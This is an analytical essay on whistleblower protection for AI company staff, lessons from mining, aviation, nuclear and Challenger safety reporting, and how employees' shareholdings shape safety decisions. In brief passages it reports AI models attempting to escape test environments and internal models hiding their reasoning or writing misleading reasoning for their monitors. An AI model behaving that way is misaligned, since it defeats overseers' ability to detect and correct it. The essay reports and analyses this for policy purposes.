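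The same tests apply if the researcher goes to a regulator, such as California's attorney general or a federal agency. The federal bill would also cover reports to members of Congress. The researcher would keep their job, but the official might have no authority to stop the danger. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but this company has committed none. The office can pass the report to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but SB 53 does not give it power to halt the model.

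If, however, the company had promised in its published framework to keep its models' reasoning readable, abandoning that promise would be a breach that the attorney general could punish. The company could amend the framework, but it would have to publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Staff could use that requirement to make a private design decision public.

SB 53 does not protect employees who report concerns to an outside evaluator. It protects reports to colleagues with authority to investigate, but those colleagues must be covered employees themselves, which rules out the staff of an organisation such as METR. The federal bill is slightly looser because it protects reports to "another individual working for the employer" who has authority to investigate. An assessor contracted to work inside the company might fit that description, but an informal contact at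 a safety nonprofit would not. The federal bill could also protect the assessor as a contractor if the company paid them.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. They deny it. SB 53 does not protect reports to such organisations, even when they warn of a real danger. The researchers would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI was really punishing them for what they had told their managers.

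California may have made this gap easier to close. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws that create a system for certifying independent AI evaluators and a register of AI auditors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Legislators who worry that staff will send secrets to anyone claiming to be an evaluator could limit protection to reports made to certified evaluators.

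If the researcher goes to a journalist, SB 53, the federal bill and Section 740 offer no protection. The EU directive might help someone who works in Europe, but only if they could point to a breach of the AI Act. The researcher could argue that the company had failed in its duty to reduce the most serious risks from its model, but that case would be hard to win because no rule was clearly broken.

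The researcher therefore has some protection when speaking to people who may be unwilling or unable to act, but almost none when speaking to those best placed to judge the design or publicise it. The fourth principle of the Right to Warn letter would have filled this gap, but no American law discussed here includes it.

### Objections

#### Leaked secrets

In 2024, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected to the Right to Warn letter in a reply reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He accepted that AI needs some kind of whistleblower protection, but he thought that disclosing a frontier developer's confidential information could be "outright dangerous" and that the signatories were asking for safety staff to decide for themselves when to do it. He also argued that company leaders tolerated, and even supported, constant public talk about the risks of AI because they trusted staff not to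 share confidential information. He feared that this tolerance might end if employees broke that trust.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, distinguishes trade secrets from confidential information, which companies often treat as the same thing. He defines trade secrets as information about how systems work that could help another organisation copy them. Confidential information is anything the company has not made public, including internal discussions and safety systems that give it no competitive advantage. The distinction would leave room for warnings about overruled safety teams, but it is less useful for the unreadable model, whose design is both a trade secret and the source of the danger.

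Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories but also thought the fourth principle asked a lot and was "not obviously a good idea". He suggested that a person facing an extreme danger might have to break the rules and accept the consequences, which he called a duty to warn rather than a right. This approach would keep ordinary leaks rare, but it relies on people being willing to risk most of their wealth, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

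Achiam's objection is much weaker against the laws than against the letter. SB 53 and the federal bill cover only reports to public officials or people inside the company. California also exempts these reports from public records requests, and officials must consider trade secrets and national security before passing a report on. The federal bill protects only a "lawful act", so a company could still argue that an employee's disclosure was illegal.

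#### False alarms

Employees can be wrong, and a regulator who receives hundreds of mistaken warnings may miss the accurate one. There are many incidents employees could warn about. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI and other companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in autumn 2026, including attempts by models to escape their test environments.

The usual answer to concerns about mistaken reports is that the employee needs reasonable grounds. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. A mistaken report made in confidence also does less harm than a mistaken story in the press, because an official with enough technical staff can check it before anyone outside hears of it. Protection from dismissal encourages employees to report, but it doesn't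 by itself help anyone assess their reports.

A high threshold such as California's doesn't necessarily reduce false alarms. It may lead employees to exaggerate, because the law protects a warning about 60 possible deaths but not one about 40.

#### Overlap with existing law

AI company staff are already covered by state whistleblower laws, securities rules and workplace safety law, so the case for a new statute is weak where a company breaks existing law. The case is stronger for dangers that break no law, because the existing rules differ by state and an employee may need a lawyer to find out which apply before saying anything. New York avoids most of this problem by applying one standard to dangers in all industries. If every state did the same, AI staff would have less need for their own law.

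New federal law could also remove existing protection. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan and another House member developed from a larger draft, would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). It is unclear whether the Act would also replace the whistleblower part of California's law, SB 53, which is in the state's Labor Code. If only the duties on developers disappeared, Californian staff could still report catastrophic risks, but they would lose the easier option of reporting that a company had broken its own safety framework. The larger draft also included whistleblower protections, which Congress would need to pass together with the new federal rules to avoid leaving staff with less protection than they have now.

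## What do other industries show about worker influence on safety?

Mines, airlines and nuclear plants had to deal with worried workers long before AI companies did, and some of these industries count their accidents. Researchers can use those counts to study whether an operation gets safer when its workers have more influence, which they can't learn from the letters and resignations at AI companies.

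The best evidence comes from American coal mines, where a union with power over working conditions seems to have saved lives. Evidence from the other industries mostly shows what makes people speak up, or what happens when they do without any power over the decision.

### Unions in coal mines

Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, compared union and non-union mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, using records of 2,645 underground bituminous coal mines. The share with a union fell from 18.4% to 8.9% over the period.

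Union mines were much larger on average, so a simple comparison with nonunion mines would be misleading. Morantz therefore compared injuries per hour worked and adjusted for each mine's size, age, productivity, district, main mining method, and recent record of injuries and penalties, as well as the size of the company that controlled it. In a second version of the analysis, she added confidential government data, such as the thickness of the coal seams.

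In her main estimates, union mines had about 24% fewer traumatic injuries and 65% fewer deaths than similar non-union mines. Traumatic injuries are visible ones such as fractures, burns and amputations. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%, because there were only 353 deaths, 75 of them in union mines.

Union mines also reported about 15% more injuries in total, but the excess came entirely from non-traumatic injuries, such as repeated strain, which are hard to verify. A miner who fears the boss may not report a sore back, while a union may help its members claim for one, sometimes too generously. If reporting habits explain the difference, union mines should compare better on injuries that are harder to conceal, and best on deaths, which can't be hidden. They do. Ranking AI companies by the number of incidents their staff report would have the same problem,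 since the most open company could look the most dangerous.

The United Mine Workers could make mines safer through committees that inspected them and accompanied federal inspectors. In extreme cases the committees could shut down a hazardous section, a power the union had won in its contract with mine operators. Unionization appeared to reduce traumatic injuries only in the larger half of mines, perhaps because small mines had too few people to run an active committee. The reduction was also small until the late 1990s. Morantz thinks the delay most likely occurred because the union needed years to train members to use their rights.

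These results are correlations. Union miners were older and may have been more experienced, and Morantz had no data on this for individual mines. But most researchers believe that dangerous mines are more likely to unionise, which would hide part of the union's benefit. Comparing the same mine before and after it gained or lost a union would avoid some of these problems, but only 164 mines with usable data changed status. In those mines, traumatic injuries showed no clear difference, while deaths were about 60% lower under a union. Morantz gives these results little weight because more than half of the mines had a major disruption, such as a change of owner, around the time their union status changed. Studies of the 1970s had also found that union mines were no safer, or were even more dangerous. Unions probably do make mines safer, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

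### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board. Employees exposed 17% of these, more than any other group, while auditors exposed about 10% and the securities regulator 7%.

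Employees do well because they come across evidence at work that an outsider would have to search for. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. More than a third hid their identity.

Money affects whether employees come forward. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can collect between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. Such frauds are common in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds the researchers studied, compared with 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after they adjusted for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare than elsewhere, so the rewards don't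 seem to have produced many false claims.

The percentages imply that the healthcare result rests on only roughly 20 frauds, of which employees exposed about eight. But other evidence supports it. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis estimated that $1.9 billion of whistleblower settlements over Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans, saved nearly $19 billion by deterring other fraud. Patients' health also improved modestly after a case involving fraudulent spine surgery.

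The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened protection from retaliation for employees who report fraud. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this had any effect, though their data cover only about two years after the law passed. They recommended extending rewards for whistleblowers to corporate fraud in general.

This scheme would be difficult to copy for AI safety because the reward is a share of the money recovered, such as 15%, and a warning about a model that has not yet harmed anyone recovers no money. A government could instead pay a fixed reward or a share of any fine, though it could only impose a fine if a company had broken a rule.

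### The night before the Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced the loss to seals that should have kept hot gas from escaping through a joint in the right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, had warned NASA about these seals the evening before the launch.

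The rubber rings in the joint stiffened in the cold. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack when you need a sponge. He had already written in a memo, which the Online Ethics Center reproduces, that Thiokol was "in jeopardy of losing a flight". On the coldest previous launch, the seals were at 53°F (12°C), and the leakage past the first ring was the worst so far. The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C).

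On a conference call that began at 8:45 pm, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran NASA's booster project, objected that the new limit might prevent a launch until April. Someone pointed out that seals had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly was asked to quantify his concern but couldn't.

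Thiokol then left the call to talk privately. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision without the engineers. After about half an hour, Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

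Hardy had said he would not recommend launching against Thiokol's advice. This gave Thiokol's managers something close to a veto, but its engineers could only try to persuade those managers, who were also thinking about NASA as a major customer. The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at NASA's urging, to accommodate that customer.

The burden of proof had also shifted. Normally a contractor had to show that its rocket was ready to fly, but Lund testified that his team had to prove that night that it would fail. The engineers might have made a stronger case with more time. Nobody on the call pointed out that, before Challenger, the seals had been damaged on all four flights where their temperature was below 65°F but on only three of about twenty warmer flights.

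The officials with the final say never heard the objection. NASA passed problems up through several levels of management, and Mulloy considered this one settled at his own level. The launch director testified that he would not have launched had he known about it. The engineers had no way to stop the launch themselves or to reach him. A rule that sent any unresolved safety objection straight to the launch director might have been enough to stop the launch.

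### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend, and the plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly made the same mistake. Their company warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the rest of the industry.

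The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report hazards. Many were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has therefore collected the reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove names and other identifying details, then pass on warnings to the FAA and the industry.

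The system also offers limited immunity. If a pilot strays from an assigned altitude and reports it within ten days, the FAA won't impose a fine or suspend the licence, even if it later finds out another way and decides that the pilot broke a rule. It will still record the violation. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot who has committed another violation in the past five years can't use it. FAA rules also bar the agency from using the reports themselves as evidence for penalties, unless they concern crimes or accidents.

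This gives people a selfish reason to report, and they send in tens of thousands of reports a year. It is hard to say how many accidents the system has prevented, because it covers the whole country, which leaves no comparison group, and many other things made flying safer over the same decades. NASA's reports are also voluntary, so they can't show how often a problem occurs.

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report someone else's conduct. The aviation system also protects people who report their own mistakes, which might be just as useful to an AI company. An engineer who accidentally gave a model internet access by misconfiguring a test environment would have good reason to fix it quietly. If the engineer had immunity and could report the error to a neutral body, other companies could learn to check for it.

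### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects American nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to raise concerns with managers and with the NRC without fear of retaliation. It set out this expectation in a 1996 policy statement, which isn't legally binding.

The binding rule, Section 50.7 of the NRC's regulations, is narrower. It bars plants from punishing employees for reporting possible violations to managers or to the NRC, or for refusing to do something unlawful. The NRC can fine a company that breaks this rule, or suspend or revoke its licence. Employees can separately seek reinstatement and back pay through the Department of Labor. The rule also forbids agreements that discourage employees from raising concerns, so a plant could not have used terms like OpenAI's old ones to keep staff from going to the regulator.

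Like many American laws, the rule focuses on violations. This leaves out fewer dangers than it would in AI, because detailed requirements cover most of what can go wrong in a reactor, and a plant must also find and correct its own safety problems. So an engineer who spots a danger can usually connect it to a requirement.

The NRC can also act when a plant's culture fails. In 1996, after employees at the Millstone plant in Connecticut complained of ignored warnings and retaliation, the NRC ordered the owner to bring in an independent team to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. The reactors were already shut and the owner needed the NRC's approval to restart them, which gave it a far stronger reason to listen to its staff than a policy statement could.

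### What worked, and what AI companies lack

| Setting | Protection for those who speak | Independent recipient | Power to stop work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union coal mines | Union contract and federal law | Federal inspectors | Union committees | Fewer deaths and traumatic injuries |
| Corporate fraud | Weak, but with rewards for some | Courts and government | None | Employees expose more fraud where rewards exist |
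| Challenger | None that helped | Never reached | Managers only | Launch went ahead |
| Aviation reports | Limited immunity | NASA | The captain, for a single flight | Many reports; effect on accidents unmeasured |
| Nuclear plants | Ban on retaliation | NRC | Reactor operators and the NRC | Effect on accidents unmeasured |
| Frontier developers | Partial, varying by state | Officials, and assessors with limited access | No known right for staff | Too early to tell |

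Wherever reporting works well, workers who report problems are protected and their reports go to someone independent. Evidence from mines suggests that the power to stop work matters too, although Morantz couldn't separate its effect from the effects of training and extra inspections.

Frontier developers have some of the first two, through California's law and the outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic. But they have no system like NASA's through which staff at every company could confidentially report their own errors.

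Compared with workers in other industries, employees of frontier AI companies most clearly lack the power to stop work. A committee of directors can halt a release at OpenAI, but it depends on somebody telling it about a problem, roughly as the Challenger launch director did in 1986. A developer could let any two members of its testing team delay a release for three days while that committee heard their objection. Some delays would prove unnecessary, and a rival might gain three days, but this would be much less disruptive than the indefinite vetoes that executives might fear.

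### Limits of the comparison

Miners have a direct interest in safety because a weak roof may kill them if they ignore it. AI researchers who ignore a flaw in a model share the danger with everybody else, and their own shares would lose value if the release were delayed. Coal miners' pay doesn't usually include a stake worth millions in the mine. AI researchers could therefore have the same power to stop work as miners and not use it.

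AI researchers are also harder to replace than most miners, so they could probably win such rights without a union if enough of them wanted to.

The other difficulty is that there is no record of the AI accident that people fear most. Morantz needed 18 years of data and 353 deaths to produce a rough estimate. Suppose each of five AI companies had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that strong worker influence halved that chance. Over ten years, the expected number of catastrophes would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The most likely number is zero in both cases, so nobody could tell from the record whether worker influence had helped, and even one catastrophe might do too much harm for the industry to learn by trial and error.

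Nuclear regulators face a milder version of this problem, because serious reactor accidents are rare. The NRC studies smaller failures and estimates how close each came to damaging a reactor core. It can do this because engineers know which pumps, valves and power supplies would have to fail, and in what order. AI companies also have plenty of smaller failures to study, including the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has a comparably tested account of how a model's misbehaviour would lead to a catastrophe. Without one, a fall in small incidents would be encouraging but weak evidence that the largest risk had also fallen. As in the mines, people might simply have stopped reporting them.

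## Does employee influence favour safety or commercial success?

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock-market listing on record. Compton (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires* that its roughly 5,300 employees together held equity worth about $232 billion. Five days after the listing, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described staff who doubted that their companies could safely release their newest models. An employee can have a large financial stake in a company's growth and also seriously doubt the safety of what it is building.

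There are three main views of how staff will use their influence. The first is that they will protect the company's growth, because they own part of it and chose to work there. The second is that they will hold the company back, because they see the dangers first and executives are afraid of losing them. The third is that they will push for whatever opinion is common among them, and will succeed mainly when investors want the same thing.

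### Employees as defenders of growth

Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, said in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that if a company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, "the stock price will react" and investors will have reasons to press it to change course. Employees who own shares would also lose money if the price fell, and Tallarita thinks this could affect how they approach questions of risk.

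Employees can favour commercial success without being greedy. People who think nobody should build advanced AI seldom apply to a company that builds it, and many applicants believe the company's success is good for the world. The Week's *Anthropic*, a digest of press commentary, cites a former employee who said many colleagues think it "responsible" for the company "to acquire more power". If a careful company can only set the industry's standards while it is among the leaders, anything that slows it down also has a downside for safety.

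Some OpenAI staff favour releasing models for a different reason. In an exchange that thezvi reprints, an employee who posts as roon defended the company's practice of releasing models in stages and learning from how people use them. Roon wrote that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the company will have learned this "thanks to the process of iterative deployment".

Tallarita also described how staff might help defeat a safety body. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to protect the company's mission and can appoint four of its seven directors. Dissolving the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Tallarita said that in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee". That would resemble events at OpenAI in November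 2023, when staff with a pending share sale helped bring back the chief executive investors wanted.

The employees' votes may not matter much, though. According to the NDTV opinion column *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, the founders hold 50.1% of the voting rights. If those votes count towards the required majority, the founders could dissolve the trust on their own. They would still need the staff, as Sam Altman did, because a company can't carry on without them.

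### What a delay costs an employee

OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and the company later bought back about $7 billion more. Anthropic's listing involved much larger sums. At the offer price of $83 a share, the average employee's stake was worth about $44 million, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*.

That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. The seven founders each hold more than $20 billion, and if the $232 billion includes them, everyone else's average drops to about $17 million. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that as many as 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would put the median holding just above $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimated that only about 2,800 current and former employees held even $1 million in vested equity. Both firms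 used models because Anthropic's filing gives no individual figures.

As an illustration, suppose an employee holds $4 million in shares and the company delays a model to run more tests. If the delay cut the share price by 15%, the employee would lose $600,000 on paper. That is probably more than their annual salary, and they might otherwise support the delay.

Shares also give their owner a reason to avoid disasters, but a weaker one than it may seem. Suppose that releasing the same model without the tests carries a 10% chance of an accident that halves the share price. The expected loss is 5% of $4 million, or $200,000, so the employee would still be better off financially if the company skipped the tests. The chance of an accident would have to exceed 30% before the tests were worth their cost to the employee. This calculation counts only harm that lowers the share price, so even if a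 disaster killed thousands of strangers, the employee might lose no more than the $4 million.

Delaying a model might not lower a company's share price. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The shares rose 15.9% that day, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Someone with $4 million in shares at the previous close would have gained about $634,000.

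The market's reaction doesn't show that investors reward caution. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that index funds had to buy the stock at that day's close because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The news was also partly old, because Anthropic had told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The delay didn't affect products already on sale, including two upgraded models released ten days before the listing. If Anthropic loses customers because training started late, that will happen months from now.

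The shares have also moved a great deal for other reasons. They opened at $111.50 on the first day and closed at $97.17. By the morning of 24 November they were trading below the $83 offer price, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Axios published its report on staff doubts that day, but AI stocks in general had been falling since the week before. With swings of 25%, an employee would have trouble working out what one safety decision had cost.

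Anthropic's rules on when staff can sell shares also affect their incentives. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Employees who expect to sell about a third of their shares after the results have a strong reason not to want bad news before then.

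The same rules could also make staff more influential. An adviser to Anthropic employees told Business Insider that executives can discuss sensitive matters more openly when staff can't trade on what they hear. Staff who hear more have more chances to object. As with earlier share sales, cashing out also makes it easier to leave. Someone with $10 million in shares who sells 45% of them at a steady price would receive $4.5 million before tax.

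#### Pledges and sacrifices

Many of these shareholders intend to give away much of the money. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. If the employee with $4 million had made the founders' pledge, a 15% fall would cost them $120,000 and the causes they support $480,000.

A pledge to donate shares weakens an employee's selfish motive for wanting a higher share price, but it doesn't remove the wish. It may even make the wish easier to defend, because an employee who plans to fund AI safety research or malaria treatment can sincerely say that a rising share price will save lives.

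Other employees, such as Jacob Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, have given up or risked money to speak or leave. Coxon's first Anthropic shares would have vested at about the time of the listing. On the day trading began, he was outside the company's headquarters with more than 100 protesters (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*). These two cases show that some employees will speak or leave despite the money, but they don't show how common this is, because people who stay silent to protect their shares have no reason to say so.

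Owning shares doesn't seem to stop employees worrying about AI. Anthropic's earliest employees have gained the most, since options granted up to 2023 let them buy shares at an average price of 52 cents. But Samuel Marks says that concern about AI at the company rises with seniority. If he is right, the people with the most to lose from a fall in the share price are also among the most worried. They have kept building AI, however, so their wealth may affect their actions more than their beliefs.

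### Employees as a restraint

Wiblin argues for the opposite view. He says staff who object loudly, and sometimes resign and speak in public, have achieved a "pretty remarkable" amount for the modest effort involved. He attributes this to executives' fear of losing talent and to the many people inside the companies who want to do the right thing, which means an objection often reaches somebody who already partly agrees. Governments can take years to pass a law, and Wiblin argues that there often won't be time to wait for them.

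Employees are well placed for this role because they use models months before the public does. The people Mills interviewed said that some internal models hide their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it to satisfy the humans monitoring them. An outsider would have little chance of discovering this before release.

If Wiblin is right, outside critics also gain influence through the company's staff. The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement criticising the risks that Anthropic was taking (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, in the centre's newsletter). The statement now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. It might matter to researchers choosing between Anthropic and another employer, even if investors ignore it.

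The dispute over Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Wiblin urged the staff to oppose, is a useful test of whether employee influence favours safety or commercial success. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a single court in Washington, and each order would expire after 45 days. Anthropic later gave way on the points that would constrain it least, offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. When Wiblin made his appeal, it had not offered to let states halt training.

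Spotting a danger early doesn't help if managers go ahead anyway, as OpenAI's managers reportedly did with the company's tests before the Hugging Face attack. Some employees who spoke to Mills felt that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared that they would put profits before safety. These employees would have less reason for that fear if they could reliably restrain their employers.

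Anthropic's speed suggests that its employees are not restraining it strongly. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, mainly with the help of AI. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), Amodei compared the company's choice to driving at 90 miles an hour, up from 60, when it could drive at 200. Wiblin could fairly reply that Anthropic would be moving even faster without its worried staff, and nobody can test that.

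The six-week delay might be an example of such restraint. Amodei said that he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. The delay came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Outsiders can't tell how much Amodei was responding to his own employees.

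### Employees as an amplifier

Both of these views assume that staff lean in a particular direction. But tactics such as letters and threats to leave work just as well for employees who want a faster launch as for those who want a slower one. Employee influence favours whichever opinion is common enough for staff to act on together.

Opinions inside a company can also become more uniform. Former Anthropic employees told an NDTV columnist that it was hard to contradict the company's view on existential risk when talking to colleagues. Staff who believe that the most responsible company must stay ahead would press for better safeguards and more testing, but would be much less likely to press the company to stop.

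Investors' losses make it more expensive for a company to give in to staff who want a delay. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers must decide whether to launch a model or delay it. Each researcher who quits costs the company $5 million, and a delay costs investors $300 million. Whichever option the company chooses, 10% of the researchers who wanted the other one quit.

- **Investors indifferent.** If the delay cost investors nothing, a bare majority of staff could decide the matter, because the company would choose whichever option lost it fewer people.
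- **Investors opposed.** The company will delay only if launching would lose it at least 60 more people than delaying, since 60 departures cost $300 million. That requires 800 of the 1,000 researchers to favour the delay, so that 80 would leave after a launch and 20 after a delay.
- **Investors opposed, worried staff more determined.** If 25% of those who want a delay would quit over it, and only 5% of those who want the launch, about 370 researchers would be enough.

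The figures are invented, but they illustrate where Wiblin and Tallarita disagree. Wiblin's view holds if worried employees are much more willing to leave than their colleagues, because a determined minority can then outweigh both the majority and the investors. But large shareholdings may make worried employees as reluctant to leave as everyone else, in which case Tallarita is right. A survey of what staff believe would not settle this unless it also covered whether they would leave.

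### What staff think

More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believe the most advanced internal models can be made safe enough to release. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models altogether. There was also debate about keeping the best models for internal use, which would satisfy people worried about public misuse but not those worried about losing control. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

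This is good evidence that some people in both companies have serious doubts, but it is poor evidence of how common those doubts are. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and even 30 Anthropic employees would be only about 0.6% of its staff. Alarmed employees also have more reason than others to talk to a reporter. "Many" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, which has some value because they work together, but people tend to discuss their fears with others who share them. According to IBTimes UK, the commentator Andrew Curran dates the change in mood among the people he knows at these companies to June 2026, but those people are no more representative than the reporter's sources.

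Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by early September. Because they signed openly, this is a reliable minimum for the number who wanted tools to slow AI development. The count doesn't show what percentage of employees agreed, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the statement. Signing also didn't commit anyone to accept a delay at their own company, let alone to resign over one.

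Accounts of Anthropic's culture conflict. Three former employees and two other people who know the company told Nolan that its safety-minded culture had come under strain as it grew. The Week's digest describes staff who care less about their new money than about what AI will do to the world. Amodei has warned that more people are joining for the pay. Each account could be true of a different group of employees. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least 82% of the present staff have joined since then, and early employees' descriptions of their colleagues may no longer fit most of the staff.

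The 2022 survey on extinction risk covered machine-learning researchers in general, so it can't show what people at frontier developers think now. An outside body could run an anonymous survey of 400 randomly chosen Anthropic employees, which would measure any opinion to within about five percentage points. To be useful, the questions would have to be about particular decisions. For example, the surveyors could ask employees whether they would support delaying the next model by three months, whether they would still support the delay if it cost them 15% of their shares, and whether they would resign if the company refused to delay.

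### The cases compared

The table sorts the main episodes described so far by what employees or former employees wanted, whether investors stood to gain from it, and what happened. "Restraint" includes limits on military work and political spending as well as on dangerous models, so it is broader than safety in the technical sense. Investors rarely stated a position, so the column on investors is a judgement based on what the company had at stake.

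| Case | Direction of the demand | Investors' interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Restraint | Mildly against | Contract lapsed; weapons pledge lasted until 2025 |
| OpenAI, Altman's return (2023) | Keep the company and its leader | In favour | Full success within days |
| OpenAI, exit agreements (2024) | Freedom to criticise | Little at stake | OpenAI withdrew the terms |
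| OpenAI, restructuring (2025) | Restraint | Against | Went ahead, but the nonprofit kept control |
| "We Will Not Be Divided" (2026) | Restraint | Against | OpenAI signed, then limited surveillance |
| Google, classified work (2026) | Restraint | Against | Google signed |
| OpenAI, Leading the Future (2026) | Restraint | Probably against | A post distancing the company |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Tools to slow down later | Little at stake for now | Two companies endorsed it; no US rule yet |
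| Coxon's resignation (2026) | Restraint | Against | Worldwide attention; small effect on company plans |
| OpenAI, dismissed researchers (2026) | Outside auditors and readable reasoning | Mixed | Dismissals stood; OpenAI signed four assessors |

These cases fit the amplifier view best. Employees won quickly and almost completely in only one high-stakes dispute, when they and investors both wanted Sam Altman back at OpenAI. When employees asked for restraint that went against investors' interests, they usually got a smaller concession, such as an extra clause or a public statement. The exception is Project Maven, where Google gave up one contract, along with defence work that it later resumed. In OpenAI's restructuring, the former employees' side made lasting gains because two attorneys general could refuse their approval.

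In 2023, investors agreed with the staff. It was also the only case in which nearly the whole staff threatened to leave. Investors' support and the staff's threat are connected, because employees who own shares are more likely to sign a demand that protects the share price. With only one case of this kind, there is no way to tell whether the staff would have won with as many signatures if investors had opposed them.

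Like the open letters, these cases leave out times when employees quietly persuaded a company to be more cautious, so the table understates their influence in favour of restraint. The cases also leave out letters that stalled after a handful of signatures, and including those would make employees look less influential, whatever they wanted. Employees who want growth are probably the least visible. They rarely need a letter, because executives and investors already want to launch, and their influence may consist of a team arguing for an earlier release date and getting it.

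Better evidence would have to come from the companies' own records. An assessor with access to launch decisions could count how often staff asked to delay or speed up a launch, and note how managers responded each time. The outside evaluators at Anthropic may already be able to do this.

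## How can employee influence be represented in a safety control structure?

A safety control structure is a diagram of who constrains whom in a system, with control actions running down the page and feedback running up. In a standard diagram of an AI company, the staff would sit near the bottom, receiving orders and sending up reports. An engineer who relied on such a diagram in November 2023 would have expected OpenAI's board to be able to dismiss its chief executive, but he was reinstated within five days of his dismissal.

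The best way to represent employee influence is probably to draw two kinds of link from the staff, showing their reports as feedback and their threats as control actions that nobody has authorised. The engineer can then ask when a threat to leave would be dangerous and what would prevent it.

### The four steps of STPA

STAMP, Nancy Leveson's account of accidents, has a companion method for finding dangers before anything goes wrong. It is called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), and Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps:

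1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, such as deaths. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, such as two aircraft flying too close together.
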